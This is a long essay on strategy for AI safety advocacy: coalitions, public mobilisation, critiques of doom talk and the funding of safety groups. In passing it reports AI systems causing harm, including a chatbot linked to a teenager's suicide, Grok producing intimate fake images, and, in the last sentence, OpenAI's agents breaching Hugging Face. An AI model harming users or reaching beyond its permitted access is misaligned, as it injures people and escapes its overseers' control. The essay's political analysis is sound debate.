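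Parents can easily imagine a child's death, and the paper's main example is Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. Online searches for "AI regulation" had stayed near zero through the 2023 open letters and the Bletchley summit, then rose in late August 2025, when his parents sued OpenAI. The paper also attributes the effect of such stories to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and concedes that it can make such deaths seem more common than they are. The rise in searches supports the paper's view that people respond to stories like this one. But heavy news coverage of almost anything prompts searches, and searching takes much less effort than writing to a legislator.

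### The film that should have failed

*The Day After*, an American television film of 1983, depicted a nuclear war through the lives of ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri. Trippenbach and colleagues list it among the films that made an issue more salient and mobilised the public, although nuclear war is also an existential threat that few people can picture. They address this counterexample in a footnote, arguing that the danger was not remote from human experience in 1983, because everyone had seen photographs of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and many millions of people had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

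This reply is reasonable for Europe and Japan, but less so for the film's American audience. Few of those viewers had ever been bombed, and anyone under about 40 was too young to remember the war. The film gave them a personal link to the threat by setting the attack in towns like their own. If a film can create that link, AI extinction may lack one only because nobody has told the story well enough.

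The footnote also leaves out the fear of death. A film about mass death should have set off the defences that the paper describes, and the paper does not explain why it didn't. The fear of annihilation evidently mobilised people without the film too. In June 1982, more than a year before the broadcast, around a million people gathered in New York to demand nuclear disarmament. Those protesters had an advantage over today's AI campaigners, because the weapons they feared already existed and had been used.

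The practical advice could be right even if the psychology behind it is shaky. Jobs and children did much better than existential risk in the paper's own message test, and extinction ranked last for moving people to act in a 2026 British trial by Social Change Lab. A campaigner can use these results without knowing what causes them, but the cause matters more when she decides what to try next. If people cannot bear to think about death, no extinction message will mobilise them, but if they only lack a personal connection to the issue, a better extinction message might.

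### Allies with power of their own

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents placed AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. But 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, and 69% of parents worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI. Women and people on lower incomes were more worried than average. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that most people see AI as part of a larger set of changes that are making life more pressured and less stable, and over which they have no say.

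Alex McCoy, who leads Humans First's work with the left, told Transformer that AI safety advocates cannot match the industry's money and political influence by persuasion alone, and need allies with power of their own. Workers can strike, customers can leave, and voters can remove a legislator. He argued that Congress will eventually pass something on AI, and that the groups that have organised by then will shape it. Organisers are used to working with grievances, and McCoy thinks that the people an issue has already hurt will "fight the hardest". With AI, these might be graduates who cannot find a first job or women humiliated by deepfakes, few of whom belong to the AI safety world.

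Advocates have many potential allies. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* cites an NBC survey in which 26% of Americans viewed AI positively and 46% negatively, and describes potential partners ranging from Sanders to Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor. Josh Hawley, a conservative senator who put lost jobs "at the top of the list" of AI's risks, worked with the moderate Democrat Mark Warner on a bill to track those losses. Opposition to data centres is even broader, with about seven in ten Americans in a May 2026 Gallup poll opposing having one built near them.

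McCoy's point about money is partly out of date. The super PAC Guardrails Alliance had $5 million when it launched in June, against more than $100 million from Silicon Valley (Constantin, 2026). But by Gage's count, super PACs on the safety and populist side went on to outspend their pro-industry opponents in the 2026 elections, by $44.4 million to $27.9 million. The industry can still afford to spend far more, and one of the groups opposing it, Public First, takes money from Anthropic.

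Some organisers see that last fact as a warning. The manager of Zohran Mamdani's successful 2025 general-election campaign for mayor of New York, now a senior adviser to Guardrails Alliance, wrote *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026) for AI safety supporters on the discussion site LessWrong. The essay argues that any rule that seriously reduces existential risk, such as a pause or a ban on superintelligence, will also reduce the companies' profits. It therefore advises readers to expect opposition from all the leading developers, including Anthropic, whose reputation as the responsible company themayadecline suspects is "a hollow branding exercise". In themayadecline's view, AI safety belongs to the same struggle against corporate power that unions and the populist left have fought for generations, and it can borrow their tactics. It will also need their patience, because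 themayadecline expects a struggle lasting decades rather than a campaign for a single bill.

### An entry point or a shared cause

John Sherman has a somewhat different idea of what the coalition is for. He says openly that extinction is his main worry, but he told Transformer that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". He imagines a family in Ohio with a data centre being built behind the local school. The father is uneasy about his employer's new AI policy, the teenage child spends hours on ChatGPT without the family knowing what for, and an older child is thinking of leaving college to work in construction. Sherman would start with whichever of these bothers the family, preferably through a neighbour rather than "strangers from a foreign land", and then move on to systems that nobody can control.

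Sherman treats present harms as an entry point. His plan works only if a mother who joins because of chatbots, for example, comes to care about superintelligence too. She might well, because asking why a company cannot make its chatbot reliably safe for her son is close to asking whether it could control something much more powerful. But she might also be satisfied with an age limit and leave. She may feel used if she learns late that the organisers had a different worry all along. Soares makes a similar complaint about advocates who conceal their real fear. Sherman can avoid this by being as frank with her as he was with the journalist.

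McCoy and themayadecline attribute present harms to a shared cause, which McCoy describes as "an unaccountable set of billionaire investors and executives" who face no guardrails and are gathering enormous power in their companies. The mother in Ohio doesn't have to change her mind about anything, because a limit on what those companies may do protects both her son and the human race. This version is also more honest about what each ally wants. Guardrails Alliance's *Who we are* describes a "big tent" of this kind, made up of union members worried about jobs, parents worried about children, AI safety researchers, and progressives with a long record of opposing corporate power.

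The case depends on the remedies being the same, and some of them are. An independent regulator, tests before release, a duty to report serious incidents and legal liability for harm could all be useful against both a manipulative chatbot and a system that might escape control. Other remedies have little in common. A county that blocks a data centre may just send it to the next county. A fund for retraining workers does nothing about superintelligence, and giving the public shares in AI companies, which might ease fears about inequality, would also give voters a reason to want those companies to grow. The argument about profits has the same weakness. Even if every serious safety rule costs the companies money, other rules could cost them money without making anyone safer. Anton Leicht fears that a coalition would bargain away its demands on existential risk altogether.

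Yudkowsky's original warning is a harder problem for the shared-cause argument because it applies to a superintelligence no matter who builds it. An elected government could nationalise the AI companies, put them under democratic oversight and pay everyone a dividend, which would cure much of what McCoy calls the disease. But if that government then built a superintelligence with today's methods, Yudkowsky would still expect everyone to die. Checks on corporate power may slow the companies down, and that could be the most realistic way to gain time, but they would not by themselves rule out building a superintelligence.

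The language of corporate power may also put off people the coalition needs. In response to Transformer's article, one reader argued that a purely left-wing movement would not sway a right-wing administration, and that conservatives would take both mass unemployment and extinction seriously if campaigners used conservative terms. Guardrails Alliance did target both Democrats and Republicans in competitive districts, according to *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026), but opposing candidates from both parties is easier than recruiting supporters from both.

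### Molly Russell and the Online Safety Act

Coalition builders also need reason to think that a law prompted by a narrow harm can grow into a broad one, and Britain offers a promising example. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017, and her family discovered that she had been looking at social media posts about depression, self-harm and suicide. In January 2019 her father, Ian, said publicly that he believed Instagram had helped to kill her. Much of the early debate was about the images in such posts and how quickly companies should take them down.

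The inquest in September 2022 drew more attention to the design of the platforms. Of the 16,300 posts that Molly had saved, liked or shared on Instagram in her last six months, about 2,100 concerned suicide, self-harm or depression. The coroner, Andrew Walker, found that algorithms had selected some of the material she saw, which she had not requested. He concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of online content", rather than recording her death simply as suicide. After that, it was harder to blame a teenager's habits or her parents' lack of vigilance.

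Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023. The law covers much more than self-harm. Platforms must reduce the risk of illegal material such as terrorist content, fraud and images of child abuse, protect children from several kinds of harmful content, and keep them away from pornography. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Ministers can add to the list of priority offences without a new act. In 2026, the government moved to bring AI chatbots under the same rules after Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced intimate fake images of real people. Parliament has kept the Act and made it stricter, even though more than half a million people signed a petition to repeal it and the Reform UK party calls it censorship.

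This case suggests that public reaction to one visible harm can protect a broad proposal that already exists. Coalition builders hope for more, that such a reaction will give the state powers it can later use against other harms. But the government published its first broad plans for internet safety in October 2017, the month before Molly died, and its 2019 white paper already covered a long list of online harms. The bill was before Parliament when the coroner gave his conclusion. Her death gave the public an identifiable victim and made the proposal politically dangerous to abandon, but the proposal was already broad.

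It did not protect every part of the proposal, either. In November 2022, two months after the inquest, ministers dropped the planned duties on material that was legal but harmful to adults, while keeping the protections for children. Public sympathy was strongest for the clauses closest to Molly's story. A campaign that relies on a death linked to a chatbot should likewise expect firm support for rules on chatbots and children, but much less for a clause on superintelligence in the same bill. It would also help to draft that clause beforehand.

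The differences between frontier AI and social media weaken the precedent further. Nearly eight years passed between Molly's death and July 2025, when the Act's main duties to protect children came into force. Parliament could take that long because the country could still learn from the damage social media did and legislate afterwards. Yudkowsky argues that this would not be possible after a superintelligence arrived, and many advocates expect one in fewer than eight years.

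The Act also works by regulating services that people use. A dangerous AI system might do its damage during training or testing, before it had any users. Rules for that stage would have to cover what companies build as well as what they sell, and chatbot scandals don't naturally lead to such rules. Ofcom can fine Instagram for what it shows a child in London because Instagram wants to keep its British users. Ofcom would have much less power over a company that trained a superintelligence in California or China and never offered it to anyone in Britain.

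## The case against building a mass movement

Soares and the coalition builders disagree about what to tell the public, but both want the public involved. Anton Leicht thinks organising the public would make good safety laws less likely. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he urged funders and policy groups to keep away from such efforts. He objected to well-funded groups that set out to create a movement, not to citizens who get involved on their own.

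### Two assets that a movement could waste

Leicht thinks that people who fear an AI catastrophe have two political assets: experts with credibility among officials, and a public that broadly supports regulating AI. In mid-2025 that support helped defeat an attempt at preemption, in which federal law overrides or forbids state laws on the same subject. The proposal would have suspended state AI laws, and 99 senators voted to strike it. By Leicht's account, Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn gave voice to opposition that senators believed was genuine, and the proposal's supporters had no good answer.

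He doubts this would have worked if safety donors had spent the previous year organising the populist right. A politician doesn't much care about the votes of 5,000 activists, but may see their activism as a sign of what many other people feel. If opponents can show that donors recruited the activists, politicians have much less reason to trust that sign, and may start to dismiss sincere supporters too. Campaigners call such manufactured grassroots support astroturfing. PauseAI had also opposed the Senate proposal, and Leicht thinks it avoided that accusation only because Bannon's effort was so much larger.

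The experts could lose credibility by being associated with protesters. Few politicians know the arguments about AI risk in any detail, so a strange or aggressive protest may be the first they hear of the subject. Leicht accepts that moderates can benefit from a radical flank when people see the two as clearly separate, but he thinks this is unlikely if the same donors fund both.

The 2026 elections partly tested the astroturfing worry, because super PACs on the safety and populist side spent heavily and openly. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged strong AI legislation much more likely after the vote than before. He attributed this to a Democratic landslide in which AI was not the deciding issue, so the result is weak evidence about whether the spending worked. But the spending evidently did not make AI too politically risky for legislators to take up.

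### Simple demands and bad policy

Leicht argues that people join a movement for a vague idea and a specific demand, and then judge its leaders by whether they stick to that demand, so a change of course can look like betrayal. But policy on advanced AI has to change often because the technology does. A movement built around stopping AI development at the level of GPT-4, or around rules for any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations, would already be defending an unworkable demand. Leicht compares this with the campaign to leave the European Union, which united people with very different grievances behind one policy. The campaign won, but the UK Independence Party could not rally the same people behind another cause.

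Some movements can change their demands because they have a visible measure of success. Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits, and point to the number of deaths each time. Campaigners against extinction risk can't see whether that risk is falling. The policies that safety experts do agree on, such as transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers, are too modest to attract mass support. Leicht therefore expects a mass movement to shift towards causes that are easier to explain, such as hostility to large companies, inequality or the environment.

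A simple demand can also do harm if politicians grant only part of it. *Press Play To Continue* (Leicht, 2026) gives the example of a pause in AI development. Leicht argues that if only the United States paused, the chips, money and talent would eventually move elsewhere, possibly beyond the reach of any democracy. Most pause advocates want an international treaty for this reason. But a treaty could take years to negotiate, and a politician facing an election wants something to show voters now. Leicht expects Congress to pass a domestic pause and promise to deal with the international part later.

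A reply on LessWrong, *contra leicht on ai pauses*, denies that a partial pause would be worse than none. It argues that a pause would buy time, and that some people who fear extinction would welcome the delay from a data-centre ban even without other measures. It also predicts that national security officials would resist a unilateral pause, and that the president would veto it or seek an international one. Leicht answered in the comments that this scenario requires a movement strong enough to overcome every other obstacle in Washington, yet too weak to stop officials from delaying its main demand for months or years.

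Much of this disagreement comes from different views of where AI is heading. Leicht thinks the current path is better than anyone could reasonably have expected, because several private companies compete at the frontier, democracies control most of the supply chain, and developers need huge data centres that governments can see. Anyone who expects that path to end in extinction has much less to lose by disrupting it. But even a pessimist should worry about Leicht's political prediction, because a pause that moved the same race to another country might gain very little time.

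### What a coalition gives up in a bargain

Leicht also expects a broad coalition to sacrifice its demands on existential risk. Groups concerned about jobs, inequality or the environment have "bigger lobbies and bigger constituencies", he writes, so they will usually win when priorities conflict. For example, Congress might restrict the release of new models but leave companies free to develop and use them internally, where a system that escaped control could still cause harm.

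Suppose a company wants to build a data centre in a rural county. Two hundred residents oppose it because they expect their water bills to rise, and ten AI safety campaigners oppose it because they fear superintelligence. The two groups demand a moratorium together, and their leaflet says that nobody should build a data centre until AI is "safe".

The developer then offers every household an electricity discount that more than covers the higher water bills. Most of the residents accept and leave the coalition, because they joined to protect their budgets and the offer does that. Some may now want the data centre, because the discount depends on it. The ten campaigners cannot accept, because cheaper electricity does not change what the company will train there. But a county council can easily ignore ten people, so the developer does not need to win them over.

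Some people in AI safety call this a conflationary alliance, meaning one held together by a vague term that its members understand differently. The residents took "safe" to mean safe for the county, while the campaigners meant safe for the human race. The same confusion exists nationally. Gage notes that "safety" means extinction risk to one political faction and bias and discrimination to another. If the two groups had discussed what they meant by the word, the campaigners would have known how little it would take to satisfy the residents. They could have looked for other partners or asked for a promise that neither group would settle alone, though the residents would have had little reason to give one.

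Real residents may be harder to buy off. In November 2026, by Gage's count, 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry. A discount will not satisfy someone who objects to the noise or distrusts the company. But residents who refuse a data centre for those reasons have not taken up the campaigners' cause.

The federal bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026 combines similar interests. It would ban new data centres until Congress passes laws that make AI "safe and effective", share out its economic gains and stop it from raising utility prices. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* points out that the bill defines neither "safe" nor "effective", and calls traditional safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the coalition. Sanders talked at length about existential risk when he announced the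 bill. Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for immigration enforcement, deepfakes and electricity costs, all of which Congress could address without doing anything about superintelligence.

The bill does contain one thing Leicht expected a coalition to drop. It would ban exports of advanced American chips to countries without laws against AI's dangers, and Sanders's summary specifically mentions existential risks. This favours joining the coalition. But the two sponsors wrote the bill without having to win over a majority, and any hard bargaining would come later. Moderate Democrats rejected the bill within hours, and Leicht doubts that an idea backed by the populist wings of both parties can win 60 votes in the Senate.

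Leicht accepts that broad coalitions are good at stopping things. Opponents of preemption only had to agree that they disliked it. By April 2026, when he published *Seductive Salience* (Leicht, 2026), they were already dividing over what Congress should do instead. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that climate groups cooperate despite many disagreements because they all want to slow and reverse warming. She was unsure whether groups concerned about AI could find a similar common goal. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, expected an alliance with broader anti-AI groups to overwhelm the safety camp with passionate people who misunderstood the problem. He gave the argument over data centres' water use as an example.

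### Warnings that attract builders

An older objection to publicity is that warning people about superintelligence also promotes it. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, has described how fear of AI and the race to build it reinforce each other. Someone who learns that AI could soon be powerful enough to take over the world, and that somebody will probably build it, may decide that a careful person should build it first. OpenAI is the main example. Bostrom's book was an influence, and Elon Musk helped found the company partly because he was worried about safety. Kulveit thought this had probably done more to speed up AI than all the promotion by enthusiasts up to that point.

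Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, which tests AI models, made a similar point in the survey of 17 AI safety experts from around 2024. He said that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong" (reported in Transformer).

This was a better reason for silence in 2014 than it is now. Companies and governments already know that advanced AI may be possible, and investors will not learn anything new from another protest. Kulveit himself thought that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had done more to spread the fear than all earlier outreach. The history of OpenAI is also a weak argument for working privately. Bostrom's book was public, but the people who responded by starting a company were wealthy, well-connected technologists, the group private advocates most wanted to reach.

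A minister who hears that superintelligence will bring enormous power might still ask for a national programme instead of a ban. Even a leading supporter of ControlAI's campaign in Britain wants more investment in British AI.

### The debate over private access

Leicht would rather keep the most delicate AI policies out of the news. In *Seductive Salience* he argues that once an aspect of AI draws intense public attention, policy on it depends less on merit than on the economy and the public mood. Voters might blame AI for unemployment it did not cause, or support whichever rule hurts technology companies most. He therefore wants experts, companies and legislators to reach compromises before an issue enters election campaigns.

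His plan begins with transparency, safety reporting and whistleblower protection. Governments would then help create a market for independent auditors of AI companies and pass narrow laws to fix the problems they found. He still thinks public pressure can be useful, as long as it comes from separate groups with their own concerns, such as artists on copyright or unions on work. He praises Encode, the youth organisation that co-sponsored SB 1047, for its work on laws against child sexual abuse material. Such groups could support particular bills without pretending to belong to one movement.

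*contra leicht on ai pauses* raises the possibility that the auditors will conclude that only a global pause would reduce the danger enough. Leicht's plan does not clearly cover this case. Preparing politically for a pause could take years, so an advocate who waited for the audit might start too late.

The plan also keeps the public out for a while, and Leicht admits this troubles him. He argues that elected representatives may reasonably try to solve a problem during their term and let voters judge the results. This is fair for technical details, but companies will lobby those representatives in the meantime. Leicht replies that the safety side is also well funded and has strong connections in Washington.

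The gains from private access have not lasted well. Trump rescinded Biden's executive order, and the EU moved to weaken its AI Act. An order without a large constituency is easy to cancel, although SB 1047 had a broad coalition and still failed. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that some safety advocates trust certain companies too much, even though all the leading developers are in the same race.

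Alex McCoy of Humans First, who expects Congress to pass something on AI in any case, regards Leicht's position as a kind of "anti-politics". He told Transformer that if the safety community stays out of politics, "its concerns will be left out". Leicht also thought Congress might act. His *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, from January 2026, advised people to prepare for the period just after the midterms, before the presidential primaries ended the opportunity. Leicht would prepare a carefully drafted law for that period rather than organise voters, as McCoy would.

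Working out of sight has also made people suspicious. A former Biden official told Politico, in remarks Transformer quotes, that Silicon Valley considers effective altruists "one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren", while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil". An adviser to Sanders has accused traditional safety groups of "coziness" with AI development. If such distrust is common, experts may have less credibility to lose than Leicht thinks, at least on the left.

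Several of the 17 experts saw the problem themselves, complaining most about insularity and overly theoretical arguments. A couple of them criticised the habit of neglecting public outreach in favour of technical work. Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, criticised the emphasis on fundraising and back-room deals. He said an outsider would find it hard to trust the field's stated motives when its actions often had the same results as "deliberate power-seeking". These insiders' criticisms cannot show that a public campaign would have done better, but they came from people who knew the private approach well.

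Leicht told Transformer that there was a "huge epistemic gap" between people who think they are insiders and everyone else, and he had no solution to it. In his comments on *contra leicht on ai pauses*, he agreed that an anti-AI movement would form whatever safety advocates did. He objects to tying existential risk to that movement, because advocates might have enough influence to damage their own cause but not enough to steer the movement. There is some evidence that such a movement would be weaker than he fears. In experiments in several countries, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* found that political messages about AI's economic effects changed people's policy preferences but made them less likely to take political action.

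## The case that talk of doom is hype, distraction or manufactured alarm

Leicht shares the fear of an AI catastrophe but objects to building a mass movement on it. Other critics object to the warnings themselves. Some say talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. Some say it advertises the industry's power and rests on something close to religious faith. Others say wealthy donors manufacture the alarm to win rules that favour certain companies. People often treat these criticisms as one, although critics who complain of distraction or hype usually want stricter regulation, while those who blame donors usually want less regulation.

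### Distraction from present harms

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that talk of existential risk draws concern away from present harms. Nature endorsed it in a June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, published a few weeks after the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. The editorial argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to own one, which attracts investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. It also said that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), it called for the organisers of the upcoming Bletchley Park summit to invite researchers who study AI's harms and people from the communities most exposed to them.

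Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, make the case with concrete examples in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of wages. As an example of distraction, they cite the summer of 2023, when AI executives met President Biden, made voluntary commitments that Hanna and Bender call "toothless", and hinted at theoretical catastrophes instead of emphasising real harms.

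Part of their essay has aged badly. They compared language models to "enormous Magic 8 Balls" that cannot reason, and concluded that machines going rogue were a fantasy. In September 2026, *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) listed OpenAI's breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in mathematics, among the reasons people had begun to take AI seriously. But the complaint about distraction doesn't depend on AI being weak, because a man arrested over a faulty face match needs a remedy however capable the newest model is.

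### What the experiments found

If the distraction hypothesis is true of ordinary people, reading about extinction should make them less worried about bias, job losses and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They preregistered the experiments, publishing their hypotheses and methods before collecting data.

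Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with short introductions, all about extinction, all about immediate harms or all about AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times to keep the style constant. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be if they happened. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

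The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines in points on the rating scale, with the adjusted P value in brackets. A P value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat a difference as reliable when its P value is below 0.05. The values are adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses.

| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
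|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | 0.28 (<0.01) | – | 0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | 0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | 0.18 (<0.01) | – | 0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | 0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | 0.36 (0.37) | 0.07 (0.71) |
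| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | 0.11 (0.67) |

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but mostly did not reduce their concern about immediate harms, and in Study 1 increased it. Participants in Study 3 rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2. As the distraction hypothesis predicts, people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened, perhaps because losing a job seems less serious when compared with human extinction. The adjusted P value of 0.051 is just above the usual threshold and is not evidence of no effect.

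Study 3 repeated the question with more people and found a small rise instead. A rough calculation from its reported figures gives a range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a drop as large as the one in Study 2 looks unlikely for Americans. Half of the people in Study 2 were British, which might explain some of the difference. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, but the title of their article makes the stronger claim that the warnings do not distract.

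### Money and legislative time

The Nature editors were mainly worried about institutions, and a survey of individuals cannot show how institutions respond. A person can worry about deepfakes and extinction on the same day, but a legislature has a limited number of hours. If a committee has one free afternoon before its session ends, the chairman can use it for a hearing on superintelligence because a Nobel laureate has offered to testify, even if voters are just as worried about deepfakes as they were last year. To detect that kind of diversion, researchers would have to track hearings, bills and grants over time and estimate what would have happened without the warnings.

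*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the distraction argument into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, lets companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that these effects draw attention away from present harms. One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in whether the argument holds.

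The paper finds little support for either premise. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, but they usually played down the risks, as tobacco companies did. Governor Newsom signed laws on deepfakes in the same season he vetoed SB 1047, and Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses. The paper also cites earlier work showing that interest in and funding for AI ethics had held steady or grown.

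This is good evidence that present harms did not disappear from politics. Something may still have been lost, because a legislature can pass more deepfake laws than last year but fewer than it otherwise would have. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are likely. For example, cleaning biased material out of training data may be a priority for someone worried about discrimination but nearly useless to someone worried about superintelligence. They also accept that the Bletchley summit emphasised existential risk, which they think is natural for an international meeting.

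Diversion is easier to look for in research grants. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, points to $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. This took money from work on present harms only if the foundation would otherwise have funded that work, and a donor worried about human extinction might have chosen pandemics over biased hiring software. The funding may also do political harm. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a non-profit that promotes fairness and accountability, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* that money on both sides had polarised the field. In her view, policymakers now either embrace "AI safety" or reject it, at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

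### Price's reply to Nature

In *Big bang, low bar*, Huw Price (2024) argues that Nature's editors overlooked a basic rule of risk management. The worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price, a philosopher, co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he was defending his own field.

Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had been aiming for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while engineers surveyed afterwards by the physicist Richard Feynman estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. Price thinks advanced AI should meet a much stricter standard because it could threaten eight billion people. He suggests commercial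 aviation's record, roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit.

One objection is that this rule would let anyone block any project by imagining a large enough catastrophe. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. In one survey cited by Hoes and Gilardi, machine-learning researchers gave a median probability of 5% for outcomes such as human extinction.

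Price's argument is effective against the editors' dismissal of the risk as "fearmongering", because they had no comparable expertise behind them and accused scientists of a magician's trick instead of engaging with what the scientists had said. The argument is much less helpful for dividing up a budget or a parliamentary session, because a danger can be worth taking seriously and still get too much money or time. Price is closer to Nature on that question than his tone suggests. He wants one community to work on both kinds of risk, since responsible regulation has to cover both.

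### Doom as advertising

Bender and Hanna also regard talk of doom as a sales technique. As the science journalist John Horgan summarises it in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, their book argues that claiming AI might kill everyone and claiming it will cure cancer both credit the technology with extraordinary powers and present its makers as heroes to whom the public must entrust its future. Horgan compares AI's leaders to mobsters setting up a protection racket.

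Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) suggests that companies make their products sound frightening because no paid advertisement could work as well. Its example is a safety document that OpenAI published when it released GPT-4, though no law required it to. The document included an unsettling story about the model's behaviour but left out the testers' prompts and interventions.

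In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Nathalie Maréchal (2026) describes a quasi-religious "AI cult" whose members expect to create all-knowing machines, upload their minds and merge with AI into a species that will succeed humanity. She thinks sensible people ignore these ideas because they sound too strange to discuss, even though very powerful men are acting on them. SpaceX, for example, told investors before its share listing in June 2026 that the industry was close to general or superintelligent AI. Maréchal worries that policymakers now accept the cult's conclusions, above all that AI will transform everything and people can only adapt, without examining the beliefs behind them.

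She is mainly criticising people who want to build superintelligence, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban it. But the two groups overlap. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, observes that effective altruists and people from related movements are everywhere among both the developers and the people sounding the alarm. Both groups assume that superintelligence is possible and may be near, and if that premise is wrong, both are wrong. This is the strongest part of the criticism. But a critic has to show that the premise is wrong, and pointing out that some believers also hope to live forever in a computer doesn't do that. Yudkowsky's argument that nobody can control such a system doesn't depend on the idea of uploading minds.

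*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) questions the executives' sincerity, arguing that any industry leader who signed the extinction statement and believed that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should have shut down the data centres at once. The executives' usual answer is that their rivals would carry on without them, which is convenient for them but not absurd. The accusation also does not apply to the many signatories who had no data centres.

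The argument that extinction warnings serve as advertising for AI is hard to support when the audience is the public. Americans have become wary of AI, and the industry's own super PACs attack "doomers". The argument is more plausible for investors, who may take warnings of danger as a sign that the technology is powerful. Even with investors, the clearest evidence is for a more optimistic message. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes how companies make AI's promised transformation of society central to their pitch for investment, and that pitch works without any mention of extinction.

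### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said in November 2025 that the warnings were making people hate AI, and that this was their purpose. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports his claim of a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In Fortune's account, he meant a network of effective altruist billionaires, with money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

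The strongest version of this criticism does not need a conspiracy, because sincere reformers and profit-seeking firms can want the same rule. Economists call such groups "Baptists and bootleggers", after the American preachers who wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales and the smugglers who profited from the ban. Marc Andreessen has applied the idea to AI, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and large AI companies as the bootleggers, who would gain from rules too expensive for start-ups to follow. Industry super PACs say the beneficiary is Anthropic. Critics of the industry make a similar charge. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid*, accuses AI firms of using unproven extinction warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals.

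AI safety advocacy does have financial ties to the AI industry. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, are among the most influential donors to AI safety, and both were early investors in Anthropic. Future donations may depend even more on the industry. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes a possible $40 billion a year in new giving that depends on two stock-market listings. One recipient of the existing money is Redwood Research, which has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Redwood, a non-profit, investigated a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

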